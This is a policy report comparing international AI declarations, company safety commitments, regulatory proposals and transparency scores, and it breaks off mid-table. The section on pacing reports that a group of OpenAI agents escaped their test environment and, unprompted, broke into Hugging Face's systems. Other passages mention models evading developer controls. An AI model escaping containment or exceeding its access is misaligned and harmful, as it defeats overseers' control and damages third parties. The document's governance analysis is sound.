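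China has endorsed the UNESCO, Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi and Carolina texts. This is good evidence that it accepts much of its rivals' vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it gives those words the same meaning. A government can endorse UNESCO's ban on mass surveillance while regarding its own cameras as ordinary policing, and no court decides whether that interpretation is correct.

### Why the US and UK stayed out in Paris

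France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its declaration called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. China and India were among the signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

The US government published no formal explanation. The best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies, and cautioned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. None of these objections concerned a particular duty in the declaration, which regulated nobody. The Trump administration was three weeks old, and refusing was an easy way to show that its policy differed from the Biden administration's, which had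 signed at Bletchley.

The British explanation was almost the opposite. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, wrote that the UK agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The UK did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Taken at face value, the British explanation is evidence against the idea that specific language drives signatories away, because the UK wanted more of it.

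This may not have been the whole explanation. A year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which Fortune (2026) describes as nonbinding and built around inclusive, human-centric development. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also describes its principles as voluntary. The declaration does not seem much clearer about global governance than the Paris one. In 2025 some critics suspected that the UK was staying close to the United States, which the British government denied. The two countries took the same position both times, though this could be a coincidence.

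The US reversal is harder to explain by a change of government, since the same administration refused to sign in Paris and endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. The National reports that the Indian text emphasizes "respecting national sovereignty", which may have made it more acceptable to a government that objects to foreign rules. Relations with India probably mattered too, although the declaration does not show how much.

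### The Carolina Principles

In September 2026, the United States hosted G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked them to support lighter regulation of AI. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the meeting that countries adopting the proposed principles would be agreeing not to write entirely new regulatory systems for AI (TechRadar, *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*).

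The agreed text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), is milder. Governments "aim to" apply existing rules for each industry "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They also aim to consider what society loses when it delays a technology. Under the principles, members should apply them flexibly and develop their own policies. The text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It also has no clause against new oversight bodies, although a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), states that there is one.

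The text is worded loosely enough to fit almost any position. The European Commission could argue that the AI Act already complies because it deals with novel risks that product safety law had missed. Kratsios presented this flexibility as an advantage, saying the principles could work "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 ministers also issued a separate statement at the meeting that uses the term "risk-based approaches", which the EU uses for its own law.

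Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that all the members had agreed, including China and Russia. The principles list no names and refer only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so the claim of unanimity comes from the host, though nobody seems to have contradicted it. Lutnick also told reporters that countries sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point", and praised members for not doing so. Such pressure makes a consensus text weaker evidence of agreement than a declaration that each government must choose to sign.

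Disagreements over AI continued after the text was endorsed. The Star reports that in the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology, warned of attacks by rogue AI models and wanted governments to coordinate closely against them. The EU was already under US pressure over its digital rules, and accepting a flexible text may have been an easy concession. G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the principles at their December summit in Florida.

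### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the best-known joint promise by companies, at the AI summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

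The commitments are more demanding than anything governments agreed to at Bletchley. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds for the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

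That promise could cost a company billions of dollars, yet rivals from several countries made it together. One reason is that each company sets its own thresholds, chooses how to test for them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, but gave no outsider a veto. They could also withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They did not settle who judges compliance or what happens to a company that fails to comply.

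Governments at the same summit committed to less. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not join that statement, even though a Chinese company had signed the commitments the day before.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a harder test for companies. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for these models. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of the most capable models agree to assess severe risks and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. They also agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within set deadlines, as short as two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption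 of critical infrastructure.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms whose models were not powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so they committed to less by signing. No Chinese company was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

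xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the AI Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Under the copyright chapter, developers agree to respect website owners' machine-readable instructions not to collect their content, and to take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works. These promises affect the data a company can train on, which gives any developer a commercial reason to resist them.

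Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. At the time, Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models. Incidents are harder to track when thousands of other people run a model on their own computers, so some of the duties may have looked more burdensome to Meta than to a company that controls access to its models. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must demonstrate its compliance in another way.

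Meta and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments 14 months earlier, so comparing their responses to the two agreements is a fairly good test of what puts companies off. In Seoul, both promised to withhold a dangerous model, with each company judging its own models. The European code let a regulator check compliance. Meta rejected all of it, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which included outside evaluators and incident reports. However, the code also covered copyright and documentation, which the Seoul commitments did not, and xAI's stated objections were mainly about those subjects. For xAI at least, the subject of the duty seems to have mattered more than outside scrutiny.

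A company may sign a code despite objecting to the rules. Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI while warning that the code and the AI Act risked slowing AI in Europe. Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in July 2025 in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years, and Mistral signed the code within weeks. The Commission had offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, so a company that expects to face the law anyway can reasonably sign while lobbying to change it.

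### Whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles

The newest joint text came out on 4 December 2026. King Charles had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks. In outline, they are:

1. AI is essential to human progress.
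2. Caution about the most advanced AI is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not escape accountability.
5. Humans must remain accountable when the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI's design should make it safe, honest and transparent.
8. Society should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
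9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

Press accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says that some of the most powerful AI companies "have put their names to" the principles and calls them signatories. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, says only that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them.

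The Reuters wording is the accurate one. The publisher's announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists no signatories. It describes a reception for people who had "contributed to the development of the Principles", including participants from those four companies and from Microsoft and Amazon. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), a notice from the King's Foundation, also thanks people for contributing and does not mention signing. George Osborne of OpenAI said that "we welcome" the principles, which is public support but not a promise to follow them. These sources therefore give no good basis for counting any of the companies as a signatory.

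The foundation also states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". None of the ten headings specifies who must act, by when, or who would check, but Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications". Under one of these, people should be able to appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions involving AI, in areas such as health, justice, education and security. It is unclear whether a rejected job applicant would qualify.

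News coverage can also make a principle sound stronger than it is. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a rule that humans must always control AI because the "stakes are ultimate". The principle's heading refers only to human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". This is narrower, partly because a company can remain accountable for a system that nobody supervises constantly.

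The choice of subjects is unusual, with headings for work and the environment, which few earlier guidelines covered, but none for privacy. Fairness here concerns how to divide AI's benefits and burdens, so it does not help the engineer and the regulator decide whether the hiring tool treats women fairly. The principle on work concerns better jobs and does not cover what employers owe people who lose their jobs.

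Contributors to the same principles can also want very different rules. At the G20 meeting, Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, and said companies should be responsible for making their products safe. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the same governments to establish safety testing. Both attended the Dumfries House meeting about two weeks later (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). The principle "Caution is common sense" is broad enough to accommodate both positions.

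### Whether specific texts lose support

The EU code is the best evidence that specific texts attract less support, because companies that refused some or all of it named provisions they disliked. Binding agreements seem to attract less support too. When the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, only ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. That figure somewhat exaggerates the effect, since governments take longer to approve a treaty than a declaration.

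Several detailed or demanding texts have still attracted wide support. UNESCO's members unanimously adopted a long text that explicitly bans social scoring. The OECD gained adherents to its principles between 2019 and 2024 and added detail to them at the end of that period. The Seoul commitments, which include a promise to abandon dangerous models, gained signatories after publication. Two major governments declined to sign the Paris declaration, although it required very little of its signatories.

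How specific a duty is and who has to carry it out both help explain these cases. The Hiroshima code is specific, but most of the work it describes falls to companies rather than the governments that support it. The Seoul commitments apply to the companies that signed them, but each company assesses its own compliance. The EU code gives signatories specific duties and subjects them to an outside authority, and it drew the clearest refusals. The two factors together fit the record better than specificity alone, but this explanation rests on a handful of texts, and Paris is an exception that only politics explains well.

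Companies have another reason to be careful about signing even a voluntary text, because voluntary codes, like technical standards, can end up in contracts and lawsuits, as CSIS notes. Company lawyers may prefer a general statement about human dignity partly because it is much less useful to an injured customer than a promise to run a particular test.

The UK takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester, according to ABC News. He fears the technology could escape human control. An agreement that imposed duties on governments themselves would need the backing of the United States, which spent 2026 gathering signatures in support of fewer new rules.

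## How leading AI companies want to be regulated

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have proposed outside checks on the most capable AI models, but only Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed letting a government stop a release. Meta rejects any pre-release review. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI companies to agree on when to slow down, but they disagree about how to measure the capabilities they would limit.

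### The five proposals

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the five companies' public positions in November. The table combines its findings with the companies' own documents.

| Company | May a government block a release? | Who audits? | What must companies disclose? | Should federal law override state law? | Should countries coordinate a slowdown? |
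|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with limits on the power | Independent evaluators | Safety plans, test results, six-monthly risk reports, incidents | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals | Yes, including with China |
| OpenAI | No; a federal centre tests and advises | Independent auditors every year, plus certified assessors | Safety plans, test findings, incidents | Yes, on frontier safety, once a full federal law exists | Yes, through shared standards on when to slow or stop |
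| Google | No general power; developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body | Established audit firms every year | Safety plans and incidents; audits stay confidential | Federal lead on national security, no explicit position on preemption | No proposal; wants countries to recognise US approvals |
| Microsoft (2023) | Yes, by refusing a licence | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Yearly transparency reports, notice of large training runs | No clear position | No clear position |
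| Meta | No | No proposal of its own | Early access for the government, no public reports | No clear position | No; delay would help foreign rivals |

Microsoft's answers may be out of date, because Pielemeier and colleagues had to rely mainly on its 2023 plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The newer position they report is a complaint by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which doesn't show whether the company still wants licences.

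Most of these proposals deal only with frontier models and catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's list is similar. But Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would define a frontier model by its ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and does not include loss of control. A model that tended to evade its developer's controls but could not help with such attacks or weapons could therefore count as a frontier risk under Anthropic's proposal but not under Google's.

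None of the frontier rules would cover everyday uses of AI, such as hiring. Google would leave these uses largely to existing law, although it wants "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions". A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that by separating frontier AI from everyday uses, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

### Who could stop a release

Anthropic's framework is less definite about blocking dangerous releases than summaries of it suggest. Anthropic thinks there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter them, and offers governments several options. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required test, chose an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further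 releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. The law could require it to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second rule, the agency could not stop a model that its own experts considered dangerous if the developer had completed the required paperwork and a qualified evaluator had called the model safe.

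OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI be required to test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but says its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI does not address whether the centre should be able to halt a release, but this passage does. The developer would decide whether to release a model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the system just by underfunding the centre.

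Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Google modelled FARO partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety plan. FARO's board would include industry representatives and independent directors.

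Of the companies' written proposals, Microsoft's 2023 plan called for the most regulation. It proposed a new regulator to license the data centres that train powerful models, and to license the models before they are deployed. The plan also called for "safety brakes", which would let operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure disconnect an AI system that did not work as intended.

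Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the opposite in an essay in August 2026. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. Meta proposes that companies instead give the government partly trained models and provide technical staff to help examine them while training continues. Officials might see a model earlier than under the other plans, but the company would not have to wait for their assessment.

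The US government already intervenes, so AI companies would not be free of government control without new legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a US advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A month earlier, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) complained on OpenAI's behalf about an "undefined federal process". A company can reasonably prefer a strict written rule to a lenient official who might change his mind, so support for legislation does not always mean support for more government control.

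### Audits, disclosure and state laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support independent audits but disagree on what auditors should do. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, assess the danger independently and publish any disagreement. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one.

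OpenAI proposes a yearly audit of whether a developer complies with the safety rules. Separate assessors, certified by CAISI, would examine technical matters such as security and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own procedures. They would work from a standard set of documents. The company could correct problems before the report became final, and the report would go to FARO confidentially. It is unclear whether the audits would be compulsory. The white paper compares FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

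Zuckerberg's August essay did not mention outside audits. But in September, Meta joined a voluntary White House accord with other AI companies, and Zuckerberg said they had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

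The companies disagree less about disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all require developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Anthropic asks for the most disclosure. It would require developers to publish test results with each major release and a risk report every six months, with enough of the reasoning for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion. Developers would also have to report incidents to the government within 15 days, the usual deadline under California's law on frontier models. All three companies would let developers withhold some information, such as trade secrets or details that would weaken security.

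OpenAI and Anthropic both accept in principle that a federal law could preempt state AI laws, but they differ over how strong that law must be first. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws, Congress turns them into a national one, and the national law then preempts state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Under its proposal, courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws.

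The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that borrows the title of OpenAI's blueprint, finds that the blueprint specifies preemption of state law far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted only the finished parts, states would lose their powers before the federal government was ready to take over.

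### The dispute over pacing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and, without instructions to do so, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

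Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

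Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that he had rejected earlier calls for a pause because models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had already called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Such agreement is unusual among the three rivals, but it covers only the general idea.

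The differences became clearer on 30 November, when both companies published more detail. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could raise the limits, but would have to prove their safeguards before each increase. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman would sooner give up on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) altogether than let people lose control of the future.

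The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A law on AI safety may have better prospects from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, though the White House could still resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

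### How to measure what to limit

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, with lower values indicating better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

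The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's loss figures from tests on private computer code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a small change in the measure can accompany a very large change in what a model can do. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

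Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two main objections. The first was that each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 may not mean the same at one company as at another. The second was that perplexity is measured after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore does not reflect what the model gains later from reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for high-scoring answers. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

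The example of GPT-4o and o1 is good evidence against using perplexity alone, although outsiders cannot check Anthropic's index either. But Pachocki proposed basing the limits only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). An outside body could make the perplexity figures comparable by testing every company's model on the same hidden text, though this would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

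The more important difference may be over who checks the companies. Kaplan and Amodei both want evaluators inside them. Pachocki's essay and Altman and Brockman's essay name no outside verifier, so each company would report its own results. However, OpenAI does support outside audits and government testing in its legislative proposals.

### Objections from outside the five companies

White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea that AI will make humanity extinct a "hoax". Sacks pointed out that existing rules hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools. He did not rule out a federal law, but said it had to make sense. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that would handle such a law, thought it naive to expect China to slow down because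 America did. This is a serious objection to a national slowdown, and Amodei concedes that compliance abroad would be hard to verify. The objection has less force against audits or embedded evaluators, which can be useful whatever China does.

Others think the companies ask for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, responding to Zuckerberg's essay, also asked governments for a pause, according to Fortune (2026). All three treat the danger as greater than Anthropic does, or at least trust companies less to control it.

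Smaller developers worry about who will write the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues count Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, among the competitors that have pushed back, citing its blog post on who gets to define the rules for AI. Compliance costs should not be the main problem for such companies at first, because Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most of them and OpenAI wants to cover only a "handful" of well-funded laboratories. Google's plan gives them more reason for concern because only developers of frontier models would belong to FARO. A smaller company that later built such a model would have to meet standards its larger rivals had helped to write.

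Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, objected to the idea that nobody is responsible when an AI agent attacks another company, and wanted whoever is responsible to be held accountable. Most of the frontier AI proposals focus on preventing such attacks and offer less to victims, although OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose giving companies general immunity.

Civil society groups and academics mostly object to how much the companies would decide for themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that give civil society, creators and the people affected by AI a voice. Anthropic would have an agency consult civil society when it reviews which developers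 to cover, and Google's board would have independent directors, but neither arrangement guarantees a place for groups such as trade unions.

### Commercial interest and sincere disagreement

Each company's proposal suits its business in some way. Anthropic markets itself as careful, and according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, it needs to impress investors with its safety work and protect its lead over competitors. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve that lead. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. This suggests that investors did not expect either to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

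OpenAI's plan would let it release a model over the government's objections. Google deals with regulators in many countries and would benefit if they automatically accepted FARO's approval. Microsoft rents out computing power, and a large cloud company might get data centre licences more easily than a new competitor. Meta has struggled to keep up with its rivals and has long released models that anyone can download. A pre-release review would matter more for such models because the company can't take back downloaded copies.

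But commercial interest could also explain the opposite positions, so it doesn't help much in judging whether the companies are motivated by greed or conviction. If Meta had called for a slowdown, critics could have said that it wanted time to catch up, and if Anthropic had opposed one, they could have said that it wanted to extend its lead.

AI company leaders also disagree about risk. Zuckerberg said he worried more about "centralization" than about the specific dangers that others discuss. Anyone whose main fear is that one company or government will control AI has good reason to distrust a licensing agency, but such an agency makes sense to those who fear losing control of the AI itself. Amodei worries about both authoritarian control and loss of control, which may be why Anthropic's framework includes a power to block models but so heavily restricts how that power can be used.

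Changes of position are slightly better evidence of how companies want to be regulated than the positions themselves. In September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities. One bill would regulate AI auditors and another would require safeguards for children who use companion chatbots, so OpenAI could expect at least some extra cost. But all four had already passed the legislature, and endorsing a bill that is about to become law is easier than helping to pass it.

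## Company conduct compared with company promises

Leading AI companies have kept some of their promises and rewritten several of the most demanding ones. Since the start of 2025, Google has dropped its ban on weapons work, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. But in 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in its own tests, and Anthropic lost a military contract because it would not give up two limits on how the Pentagon could use its AI.

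### How much companies disclose

Published guidelines mention transparency more often than almost any other principle, which makes it a good one to test. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 items of information that it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. Of the 100 items, 34 concern how a company built its main model, such as where the training data came from, 30 concern the model itself, including its risk tests, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses it. The researchers ask each company for a report on its practices. If a company does not send one, they gather the public information themselves.

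The average company score on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Both changes look larger than they were. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the average company used its report to publish new information on 16.6 items. For 2025 they changed the items and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's 2025 report on the index. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without these four the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

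Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's transparency score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two thirds. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% agreed in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. This gap suggests that most companies could disclose far more if they wanted to. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, were consistently more open than the rest. One likely reason is that business customers ask for documentation, while consumers seldom do. For example, an employer that has to explain a rejection to a job applicant needs to know how its hiring tool works.

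Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, users and effects on the economy. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so a customer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the questions. Stanford HAI similarly reports that almost all leading developers publish results on tests of what their models can do, but few do so for tests of responsible AI.

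These scores measure disclosure, which is only part of responsible conduct. A company earns a point if it describes the pay and protection of the people who label its data, and no point if it doesn't, regardless of how well it treats them.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

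*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company passed a question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

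Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results, but only 17% fits the individual company scores. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. They also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret. Still, at least one company passed each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed something. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the low scores on rewards, since people need to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

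Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta passed the question on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

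The two scorers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to vague wording. For example, one company promised to "empower" its trust and safety teams without saying how anyone would know whether it had. If two researchers who work together read the same promise differently, a company and a regulator probably will too.

The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the companies that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. If so, part of the apparent compliance comes from companies promising to do what they were already doing. The study did not score the companies' conduct before July 2023, so it cannot show how much of the compliance was new.

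### Safety frameworks and pledges to pause

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks of the kind promised at the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

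These criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The low scores are therefore not only the result of an impossible standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development, so an outsider can rarely show that a company has broken its promise.

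For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety frameworks, testing, whistleblower protection and harm already done. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

The table compares the three sets of scores that cover whole companies. A dash means that the researchers did not score the company.

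| Company | Wan and colleagues: disclosure in 2025, out of 100 | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments by the end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute: safety practices in 2026, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
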